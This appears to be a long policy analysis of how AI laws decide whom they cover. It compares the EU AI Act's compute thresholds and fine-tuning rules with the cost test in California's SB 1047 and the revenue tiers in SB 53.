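Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time they ran in seconds, *H* the peak speed of each chip and *U* the average share of that speed they achieved. The image generator in the Commission's sample used 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, each with a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second. At 50 percent utilisation, the total is 1.08 × 10^23 operations, just over the threshold for general-purpose models.

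The AI Office had reported 1.2 × 10^23 for what appears to be the same model, because it assumed 56 percent utilisation. That assumption changes the estimate by 12 percent, more than twice the 5 percent tolerance in the draft. The final tolerance of 30 percent is more realistic, particularly for estimates made before training ends. Developers must still document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

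However, the wider margin makes it unclear whether some models cross the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, the true figure could be above the threshold. Even a 30 percent error would leave Llama 3.1 405B far above it.

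Two technical rules limit developers' discretion in counting compute. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so training with low-precision arithmetic does not lower a developer's total. The Commission allows the 6*ND* shortcut with total parameters only for models that use every parameter on every token, so in practice developers of mixture-of-experts models count active parameters.

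### Notification before training

The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the AI Act's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission begins then. Otherwise, developers must keep tracking the compute they have used and expect to use for as long as they develop the model, including after release.

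The draft had called for an estimate of only pre-training compute at this stage, on the grounds that pre-training made up the vast majority of the total and that developers might not yet know the rest. Suppose a developer plans 8 × 10^24 operations of pre-training and another 4 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. Under the draft, its first estimate would have been below the threshold, and it would have notified the Commission only once it knew that later training would push the total above it. The final guidelines require it to notify the Commission before it starts training.

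In the notification, the developer gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and describes how it calculated the estimate. Companies file the notification through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

A company that wants to rebut the presumption can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet, along with details such as the model's architecture and data. Its best argument is that the model falls short of the most advanced current models. The further the model's compute exceeds 10^25, the harder this will be to show. The Commission does not accept safety measures as an argument, because it considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks and needs continuing attention. This partly answers Google's complaint that compute cannot distinguish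 a carefully tested model from an untested one. Careful testing helps a company comply with the upper-tier duties but does not exempt it from them. Filing an objection does not suspend those duties while the Commission decides.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Many more companies adapt models than train them from scratch. Under the Act, a modified model can become a new one, but the text does not specify when the company that modified it takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission decided that the company should take on those duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

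Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25. Meta's figure covers only pre-training, so the exact threshold is a little higher. To reach it, a company would have to use more compute on the modification than it takes to train a systemic-risk model from scratch. By the usual formula, this would require about 5.2 trillion tokens of further training and cost roughly $9 million at Heim and Koessler's optimistic price. A business that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of its own documents uses about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, around one five-thousandth of the threshold.

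The draft would have covered far smaller modifications. Its threshold was fixed at 3 × 10^21 operations, so a company that trained the same Llama model on about 1.2 billion tokens would have become a provider with the basic duties. The systemic-risk duties would have begun at about 1.2 trillion tokens. The July text raised the threshold for basic duties on this model by a factor of more than 4,000.

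The Commission chose a relative test because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed threshold would therefore have covered modest changes to large models and missed much more extensive changes to small ones. If a company retrains all the parameters, a third of the original compute corresponds to about a third of the original training tokens, whatever the model's size. California's SB 1047 instead set its threshold for fine-tuners partly in dollars.

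A relative test requires the company modifying a model to know how much compute the original used. If the company does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. Companies that modify a large model of unknown compute can therefore face a stricter limit than those that modify Llama.

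The final rule also seems to leave a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another trains it for a further 2.5 × 10^24, the total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above the threshold. Under the draft, the second company would have had the systemic-risk duties if it knew or should have known the first figure. The European Commission dropped the test based on the sum from the final guidelines. The modification used less than a third of the original model's compute, so under the indicative test the second company is not a provider, and the first company's model never reached 10^25. The AI Office had included the sum in the draft to cover this case, because nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk.

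Compute is also a weak guide to how much a modification changes a model's risk. A short run that trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests would use far less than a third of the original compute. The test is only indicative, so the Commission can treat such a case as an exception, but a fine-tuner checking its compute against the threshold would conclude that it had no duties.

For the few companies that exceed the threshold, the basic duties cover only the modification. They must document what they changed and summarise the data they added. Under the heavier upper-tier duties, a company that modifies a systemic-risk model this much must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the modified model's risks, on the reasoning that the original developer could not have foreseen them.

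A company can become a provider without doing any training. If a foreign developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market and another company builds that model into a product it sells there, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider.

### Objections from the financial industry

AFME, a trade association for banks and other firms in Europe's wholesale financial markets, argued in its consultation response that a model's users should not count as providers because of compute levels alone. It wanted supervision to cover only companies that "genuinely play the role of providers". It also pointed out that the thresholds are hard to apply because many developers do not disclose their compute, and asked the Commission not to presume that models for regulated, well-defined uses such as credit assessment are general-purpose.

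The final guidelines met some of these concerns. The substitute thresholds deal with undisclosed compute, though not generously. The exception for narrow models would cover a model that can only assess credit, but not a general model that a bank uses for that purpose, because the classification depends on what the model can do. On fine-tuning, the Commission kept compute as the test but set the threshold so high that few banks are likely to reach it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the one-third rule as a high threshold that lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burden.

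Banks that train their own models have more reason for concern, because the July list of ways to place a model on the market includes using it for internal processes that are essential to a service for third parties or that affect people's rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) therefore warns companies against assuming that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

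### The guidelines in 2026

The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines when experience or technological change warrants it, but it does not appear to have revised them in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published on 30 July, gives 10^23 as the current figure. It dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, probably by mistake, since the Commission's own page dates them to 18 July 2025. The EU did amend the AI Act in summer 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation, but the changes Mayer Brown describes mainly concern high-risk uses, deadlines and a ban on "nudifier" apps. The 10^25 presumption remains in place, despite calls to raise it.

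Enforcement has changed more than the counting rules. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

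## The case for a training-cost test, and California's SB 1047

The EU's thresholds are based only on training compute. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also used training cost. The bill, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, would have given developers duties only for models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. As introduced, it had a compute threshold and a capability test, but the cost test replaced the capability test in June. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it regulated models based on their size and cost.

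Coverage mattered because the duties were heavier than those California enacted a year later in SB 53. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required a developer to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

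### Why count dollars

Supporters could explain the bill's reach in a sentence, because founders know what they can spend on computing, whereas few people outside the field can picture 10^26 operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered critics in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, by pointing out that the requirements applied only to models costing over $100 million in computing power. The blogger thezvi gave readers a similar rule of thumb in *Guide to SB 1047*: the bill did not concern them unless they spent $100 million training a model, spent $10 million fine-tuning one that expensive, or rented out a very large computing cluster.

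A cost test also partly reflects a company's ability to comply. A developer that can pay $100 million for one training run can probably afford a safety team and an auditor. Wiener made this argument in June, saying the bill focused on "well-resourced developers", according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Supporters promised on their page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that the vast majority of AI startups would have little or no new work.

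The strongest reason for a cost test is that computing gets cheaper. A university may be able to afford a run of 10^26 operations in ten years, though only a few companies can today, and a pure compute threshold would then cover the university. Investors pressed this point. In an interview published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the firm's Anjney Midha argued that rules based on the current state of a fast-improving technology soon become obsolete. The interviewer claimed that a Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under the bill's parameters. The claim was wrong. Even at ten billion operations per second, a generous figure for a desktop computer of that decade, the machine would have needed more than 300 million years to perform 10^26. But Midha's worry about a fixed number was reasonable, and the cost test addressed it. If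 the price of 10^26 operations fell to $5 million, a university could train a model that large without being covered by the bill.

### From similar capability to $100 million

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill between February and September. The definition of a "covered model", the bill's term for a model that brought duties, changed in these steps:

| 2024 | What made a model "covered" | Developers who left coverage |
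|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Over 10^26 operations in 2024, or similar benchmark performance, or similar general capability | |
| 16 April | Over 10^26 operations, or enough compute to match a 2024 model of that size on benchmarks | Those whose models had similar general capability but lower benchmark scores |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Those who reached similar performance with less compute, and those who paid $100 million or less for 10^26 operations |
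| 18 June, committee amendments | As on 5 June, or fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Some fine-tuners of the smallest covered models |
| August, final text | As on 18 June, but the fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million | At 2024 prices, none |

Read literally, the compute clause in the first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered only models trained in 2024, before the bill could have taken effect. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explained that the year was left over from earlier drafting and that Wiener had agreed to remove it.

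In the California Legislature's text of 16 April, the year 2024 appeared only in the capability clause. That clause covered a model if its developer used enough compute that the model could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Specifying the year fixed the standard of performance. As training methods improved, developers would need less compute to reach that standard, so the bill would cover smaller and smaller training runs.

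The definition was wide enough to cover harmless models, so the April text included a "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim it by certifying to a new state office, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of its model having a hazardous capability. One way to qualify was to show that the model would be no more capable than another model that plainly lacked such capabilities or already had an exemption.

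The California Chamber of Commerce called this arrangement a catch-22 because developers had to decide before training whether a model qualified for the exemption, but could not test a model that did not exist. The early decision was a guess, but the objection was a little overstated. A developer that did not claim the exemption could still train the model if it took the required precautions, and could claim the exemption after testing the finished model.

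On 5 June the California Legislature dropped the capability clause and added the $100 million condition. SB 1047 then no longer covered developers whose unusually efficient methods let them match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations while using fewer, or developers that used more than 10^26 operations but paid less than $100 million for them.

These changes affected which future models would be covered. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of 10^26 operations.

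Two weeks later the committee moved to abolish the exemption as well. It reasoned that a bill that treats models above a certain size as inherently risky should not excuse some of them. This left the cost test as the only means of sparing small developers. It also made the bill stricter for the companies still covered, because a large company with a harmless model above both thresholds could no longer be exempted.

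### What 10^26 operations cost

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so a developer has to convert operations into chip-hours to apply the test:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{3600 \times r} \times p$$

Here *C* is the training compute, *r* the number of useful operations that one chip performs per second, 3,600 the number of seconds in an hour, and *p* the hourly price of a chip. A good AI chip of 2024 managed about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. A run of 10^26 operations therefore took

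$$\frac{10^{26}}{3600 \times (4 \times 10^{14})} \approx 69 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

At $2 an hour, this run costs $139 million, and the developer has duties under the bill. Those duties don't apply if the price is below $1.44 an hour. At $1.40, for example, the run costs $97 million.

Contemporary estimates of the cost of 10^26 operations fell on both sides of $100 million. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, roughly calculated $70 million, or $110 million on older A100 chips, figures that thezvi cited in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. Heim and Koessler also estimated about $70 million. If the lower figures were right, a developer could already exceed 10^26 operations without being covered by the bill, and only the cost test mattered in practice. Thezvi drew the same conclusion and called the 10^26 requirement effectively dead.

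This could happen even if the hourly price rose. Suppose a new chip is three times as fast and rents for $3 an hour, more than the old one. The run now takes about 23 million chip-hours and costs $69 million.

Cheaper computing therefore raises the amount of compute at which duties begin. At $1 an hour, $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations, and at 50 cents it buys 2.9 × 10^26. Higher prices cannot lower that amount below 10^26, because a model must exceed 10^26 operations whatever it costs. The bill also adjusted the $100 million for inflation from 2026. After two years of inflation at 3 percent, the cost threshold would be about $106 million and the dividing price in the example would be $1.53 an hour.

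SB 1047 required developers to calculate training costs using average market prices for cloud computing, so a company with its own data centres or a large discount could not avoid the bill's requirements by reporting low spending. The 5 June text referred to prices at the time of training, which was vague for a run lasting months. By July, the bill used prices at the start of training, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). A developer covered at a starting price of $1.50 an hour would stay covered if the price fell to $1.40 halfway through.

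The definition did not specify how many useful operations per second to assume for each chip when converting operations into cost. Two companies might each train a model with 10^26 operations at $1.40 per chip-hour, one getting 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second from each chip and the other only 3 × 10^14. If each uses its own figure, the first run costs $97 million and the second $130 million. Only the second company, which uses its chips less efficiently, would have duties, although the models may be equally capable. The bill let developers assess the cost themselves, provided the assessment was reasonable.

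### The supporters' complaint

Some of the bill's supporters thought the June amendment had given away too much. Thezvi's main complaint was that coverage would shrink over time under the June text, whereas under the April text it would have widened as methods improved. Each year, $100 million would buy more operations and developers would get more capability from each operation, so the most capable model not covered by the law would keep getting stronger.

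Suppose better methods let a company match the 2024 standard with a tenth of the compute, 10^25 operations. At $1.40 an hour, the training run would cost just under $10 million. The April text would have covered the model but the June text would not, even though the model is as capable as the one legislators had in mind when they chose 10^26.

But a company with $10 million for computing is also the sort of startup that the cost test was supposed to protect. Legislators could keep the capability standard fixed and accept that the bill would reach smaller companies each year, or keep the cost fixed and let more capable models go without oversight. The June text kept the cost fixed, which suits the aim of limiting burdens. A fixed capability standard is better suited to preventing catastrophes if the dangerous level of capability stays the same as computing gets cheaper.

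Thezvi expected the practical loss to be small because the leading companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a training run. A model just under the threshold would be well behind theirs, so its developer could have claimed the limited duty exemption anyway. However, trailing another model helped a developer qualify only if that model plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or had an exemption itself. Once the best models could help someone build a weapon, a developer a year behind would have had to show that its own model could not.

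The committee acknowledged that the legislature might have to change the $100 million threshold if the cost of 10^26 operations fell below it and models of that size proved able to cause critical harm. The state agency that could reset the compute threshold starting in 2027 had no power over the cost test.

### Fine-tuning and the $10 million rule

The early drafts contained little about companies that modified someone else's model. The April text treated any modified copy as a derivative, however extensive the changes, and placed most duties on the developer of the original. A developer that published its model's weights might therefore have been responsible for a very different model that someone else built from them.

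The 5 June text limited this responsibility. A model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original's training compute no longer counted as a derivative, and the original developer had to disclose enough about its training compute for others to calculate that threshold. Thezvi, who disliked the cost test, welcomed the limit as the fix for the bill's biggest flaw.

The Assembly committee replaced the June text's threshold of 25 percent of the original training compute with a fixed number, 3 × 10^25 operations. This was slightly more lenient to fine-tuners of a model trained with 10^26 operations, since a quarter of that compute was 2.5 × 10^25. For any model above 1.2 × 10^26, it was stricter. A company adapting a model of 10^27 operations would have taken on a developer's duties after adding 3 percent to the model's original training compute, rather than 25 percent under the June text.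 The European Commission, by contrast, later replaced a fixed number with a fraction.

The committee doubted that either number matched the risk. Leaked figures, which it treated with caution, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. The company's own guidance indicated that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of that total. Yet the original developer would have remained responsible for its model's safety after modifications using up to nearly a third of the original compute. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

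In August Wiener added a cost threshold for fine-tuning. Under the final text, a fine-tuner counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a computing cost of more than $10 million. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* described the amendment as a nod to open-source advocates.

At 2024 prices, the new $10 million floor for fine-tuning did not change which companies had duties. By the same conversion as before, the compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations takes about 21 million chip-hours, which cost $42 million at $2 an hour or $29 million at $1.40. Anyone who spent less than $10 million was therefore already far below the threshold. The floor would have exempted more companies only if chips rented for less than about 48 cents an hour. Popular summaries that put the limit at $10 million overstated the bill's reach, because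 a company could have spent $20 million on fine-tuning and still had no duties.

The cost floor was valuable as a guarantee. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, stressed that no government agency could change the floor. Even if the agency in charge had cut the fine-tuning threshold in 2027 to 10^24 operations, which would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, a startup that spent $5 million on fine-tuning would still have had no duties.

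Calvin also said that when several companies modified a model in turn, each had to reach the whole threshold by itself to count as a developer. If one company fine-tuned an open model for $8 million and another spent $8 million more on the result, neither became a developer. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from deliberately splitting a run between them.

The August amendment added the phrase about exceeding $10 million to the definition of a fine-tuned "derivative" as well. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, so the original developer's duties about derivatives did not cover it. This was probably a drafting error, since the committee had worried about such cheap modifications in June.

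### Startups, investors and open weights

Startups continued to oppose the bill despite the cost test. Y Combinator, an investor in early-stage companies, organised a letter against the bill with more than 140 signatories, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. A16z warned in an open letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI" (Fortune, 2024). Wiener replied to both firms on 1 July in a letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), that described safety and innovation as the bill's dual goals. A month later a16z (2024) wrote back that the bill would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry.

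Supporters found this hard to take seriously, since almost none of the signatories could have spent $100 million on a training run. The cost test meant that the bill would not impose safety testing on ordinary startups. But startups had another reason for concern. Many build products on models with published weights because they cannot afford to train their own. If the bill made Meta reluctant to release its next model, a startup with ten employees would lose its main input even though the law did not cover it.

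The AI Alliance, a coalition that included Meta, IBM and many startups, argued that the bill would penalise companies for opening up their models, because they have little or no control over a model once someone has downloaded it (Bloomberg Law, *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*). The Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would have to build in a shutdown capability and might be liable for uses they could not prevent. It wanted the person who intended the harm to be liable.

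The legislature largely resolved the shutdown problem. The amendments of 5 June limited the duty to copies held by the developer or a computing provider, and the committee then limited it to models and derivatives that the developer itself controlled. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which describes the August text, confirms that a developer did not have to be able to shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. Nobody can recall published weights, and Thezvi observed that the change let open models off a safety measure they could not meet.

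Liability was harder to settle. In August Wiener replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care, a familiar standard in negligence law. He also clarified that developers would be liable only for harms their model caused or materially enabled. The original developer would not be responsible if a criminal modified an open model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. Supporters added that companies could publish any model they had tested and reasonably judged safe.

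These changes helped developers whose models added little to what a criminal could already do, but they did less for developers of very capable models whose safeguards a stranger could remove for a few thousand dollars. Under the final text, a developer still had to consider in its testing how others might modify the model, and it could not release the model if modified versions posed an unreasonable risk. The bill left the courts to decide how much care was reasonable for weights that the developer could never take back. The same duty was easier to meet for a company that kept its model on its own servers, because it could watch for misuse and add safeguards later.

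Opponents of the July text had already argued that changing the threshold could not solve this. Context Fund complained in its *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* that the revision did "little else" besides changing the threshold to $100 million in training costs, and that large open models would still be hard to develop or use in California. On 7 August Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, sent Wiener a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). A group of House Democrats also signed a joint letter suggesting that the bill would slow open-source innovation. The bill's supporters called this inaccurate in *Setting the Record Straight* and said that protecting startups and open source was one of the bill's goals.

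Some opponents rejected size as a basis for regulation. The Chamber of Commerce wanted the law to address high-risk uses of AI instead. The law firm Foley (2024) drew the same contrast with Colorado's AI bill, which set a company's duties according to the sector or application in which it used a model. Under that approach, a hospital's diagnostic tool could face strict rules even if it cost little to train, while a model that cost $200 million to train would face none until someone used it for a sensitive purpose.

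The Chamber of Progress, another trade association, feared that the bill would entrench the largest developers. It argued that lighter treatment for models built on existing ones would discourage companies from training new models. The cost test weakened this argument for most entrants, since a company could train a new model for $90 million without any duties. But a startup that raised $150 million for its first large training run would have had the same duties as Google, even if it had no customers or revenue.

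## The case for a revenue test, and California's SB 53

California's next law treats that startup differently from Google. SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, keeps the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but reserves most of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Earlier versions of the bill, which Wiener also wrote, used either a cost test or a compute threshold alone. An Assembly committee added the revenue test in July 2025.

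### Duties that belong to an organisation

Many duties in frontier AI laws concern the company as a whole. A developer needs only one whistleblower channel, however many models it trains, and the same security staff may guard all of them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore argues that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

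Some of the risks they describe come from a developer's conduct rather than a model's properties. A developer might guard an important training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Other risks come from combinations of models. Suppose a developer has a very capable autonomous agent with no dangerous biological data, and a much weaker model with such data. Together they may enable something that neither could alone, but a compute threshold would cover only the agent.

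Many American rules for banks depend on the bank's size, because financial products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Rules for drugs apply to each product, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, since developers must keep defending widely used systems against new attacks. The comparison to banking suits models that a company runs on its own servers, but a model with published weights is closer to a drug, because its developer can do little about it after release.

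They also expect a test of company size to need fewer revisions than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models. Such a test also avoids a problem with laws triggered by dangerous capabilities, which would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities.

These arguments support a test based on the company, but not necessarily on its revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's own sample wording uses spending of more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Revenue's advantages are mostly practical. Companies already calculate it for their accounts and tax returns, and outside auditors check the accounts of listed companies. Nobody has to decide whether to count synthetic data or a failed training run. SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer can tell early each year which tier it is in.

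Revenue also gives some indication, though a weak one, that a company can pay for compliance. A developer with $600 million in sales may spend several times that and depend on investors to stay in business.

### What the California Report advised

Bommasani and colleagues devoted a chapter of their June 2025 report to scoping, which means deciding whom a rule covers. They distinguished four kinds of threshold and gave a precedent from another field for each.

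| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Precedent | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Employees or revenue | Businesses with at most 10 employees need not keep certain injury records | Generally undesirable |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Plants need a permit if they emit above a set tonnage of pollutants | Do not use alone |
| The model | Results on tests of hacking ability | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Promising, but hard to apply |
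| The impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act covers platforms with 45 million users | Promising, but hard to apply |

They objected that small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. They also objected that developer-level thresholds may cover huge companies in other industries that are only exploring AI, because these thresholds do not separate a company's AI work from the rest of its business. Their warning was against customary measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, such as gross revenue, and might not apply to a measure of AI spending.

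Like Heim and Koessler, they thought compute works best as a first filter. They found the monetary cost of training harder to compare across developers, which was a problem with SB 1047's cost test.

In the chapter, Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting from a rule's purpose, and wrote that an exemption based on headcount or revenue may be appropriate if the purpose is to encourage startups. A revenue test therefore suits SB 53's aim of sparing smaller companies, but does less for its aim of alerting the public to catastrophic risks.

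### From cost to compute to revenue

| 2025 text | Developers with duties | Change in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Those who trained a model with computing power costing at least $100 million | |
| 8 July | Those above 10^26 operations | Removed developers who spent $100 million on smaller runs; added any who passed 10^26 for less |
| 17 July | Those above 10^26 operations with revenue over $100 million | Removed developers with revenue of $100 million or less |
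| 5 September | All those above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Brought low-revenue developers back with light duties; lightened duties between $100 million and $500 million; removed large developers' smaller models |

The March version of SB 53 was much smaller. It protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing cluster, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener added the disclosure duties after the California Report appeared, and by 8 July the bill defined a "large developer" by compute alone. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* pointed out that, unlike SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, the bill had no dollar threshold.

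The July text included a finding that 10^26 operations "captures only highly resourced developers". Wiener agreed to delete this finding and add a revenue test of $100 million at a hearing on 16 July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The purpose was to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The committee noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure in its proposal for transparency rules. Even if the deleted finding was true, the revenue test could exempt developers with plenty of money from investors and hardly any sales. It could also exempt the poorer developers that falling computing prices were likely to bring above 10^26 operations in time.

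The committee justified the second test by quoting the California Report's conclusion that compute works best as a first filter. Its explanation did not mention the report's warning against developer-level thresholds, which include revenue. Requiring both tests solves part of the problem with such thresholds, because a bank with $50 billion in revenue has no duties unless it trains a model above 10^26 operations. But a small company with a dangerous model still gets lighter treatment. The California Report also recommended that the compute filter lead to closer scrutiny of developers, whereas the second step under SB 53 is a check of the company's revenue.

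Wiener negotiated further changes with interested groups and the governor's administration, and the 5 September text raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a second analysis written for a hearing on 11 September, lists the increase among several changes made to address opposition concerns. Other changes removed a future audit requirement and the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition. The analysis does not explain why the new figure is $500 million.

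The new threshold was five times as high but harder to avoid through corporate structure. The July test counted only the developer's own revenue, so a developer with $20 million in sales would have fallen below the threshold even if one of the world's largest companies owned it. The September text added affiliates' revenue.

The September text also applied the duties to fewer models. Under the July text, a large developer's safety protocol had to cover all its foundation models, except any it excluded with an explanation of why they posed no material catastrophic risk. The framework in the signed law covers only models above 10^26 operations. If a company trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and a small, distilled one with 10^25, the July text would have required it to cover the small model or explain its exclusion, but the signed law requires neither. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example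 of two models that are dangerous together suggests that the July approach was better, because it covered more of what the developer does.

The September text was stricter, however, for developers with little revenue, whom the July amendment had exempted entirely. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the committee that the final changes added transparency requirements for small developers, according to a CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

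### What a smaller frontier developer still owes

The signed law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), divides the duties as follows:

| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
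| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Do not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff | No | Yes |
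| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A smaller developer has to publish only the kind of basic information that any software company might give about a new product: its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Wiener told the September hearing that these companies would disclose "basic high level safety details", but they do not have to say whether they tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

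Under SB 53's whistleblower protections, staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General, and the developer must tell them about this right. Wiener said that these protections also apply to smaller models, and an employee of a frontier developer can report a danger from any of its foundation models, including one trained with less than 10^26 operations. But the protections do not extend to staff at a company that trains only smaller models, because the employer must be a frontier developer.

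Enforcement is the weakest part of the lower tier. The law's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, and Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) gives the same interpretation. If a developer with $400 million in revenue conceals a fatal incident, it breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it. Employees can still sue a developer of any size for retaliation, and a court can order the developer to stop retaliating and pay their legal fees.

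### Company-wide revenue and large buyers

The newsletter post *More on SB 53*, which appeared shortly before the final votes, criticised the bill for counting all of a company's revenue rather than its revenue from AI. It cited a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers. Any of them would enter the upper tier with its first frontier model. The post argued that this encourages such companies to license models rather than build them.

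It also conceded that the effect would be small, because licensing a model and adapting it is already much cheaper for nearly all of them. The 9,100 figure is therefore a poor guide to how many companies have duties. A retailer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations can presumably afford to write a safety framework, and the public has as much reason to want one from a retailer as from a technology company.

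The line between licensing and building is less clear than the post suggests. The post stated that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations, and a reader asked where that was in the bill. SB 53 counts compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so one could read it as assigning the combined total to whoever does the fine-tuning. But its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". Under that wording, a bank that adapts a licensed model is probably outside the law unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

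A large company might also avoid the upper tier by paying a small laboratory to train a model for it. The affiliate rule prevents this if the company controls the laboratory, but not if it is only a customer or an investor without control.

### The cliff at $500 million

Any revenue threshold creates a cliff, where one more dollar of sales brings a set of new duties. The post compared SB 53 to French rules that begin at 50 employees and can discourage firms from growing past that size. It warned that such thresholds may leave fewer challengers able to compete with the largest companies.

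SB 53's revenue threshold probably has little effect on growth. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the $500 million threshold, and most of the extra duties above it involve writing documents. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and a company is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid publishing one. Companies would have a stronger incentive to stay below the threshold if the law imposed more expensive duties, such as yearly audits.

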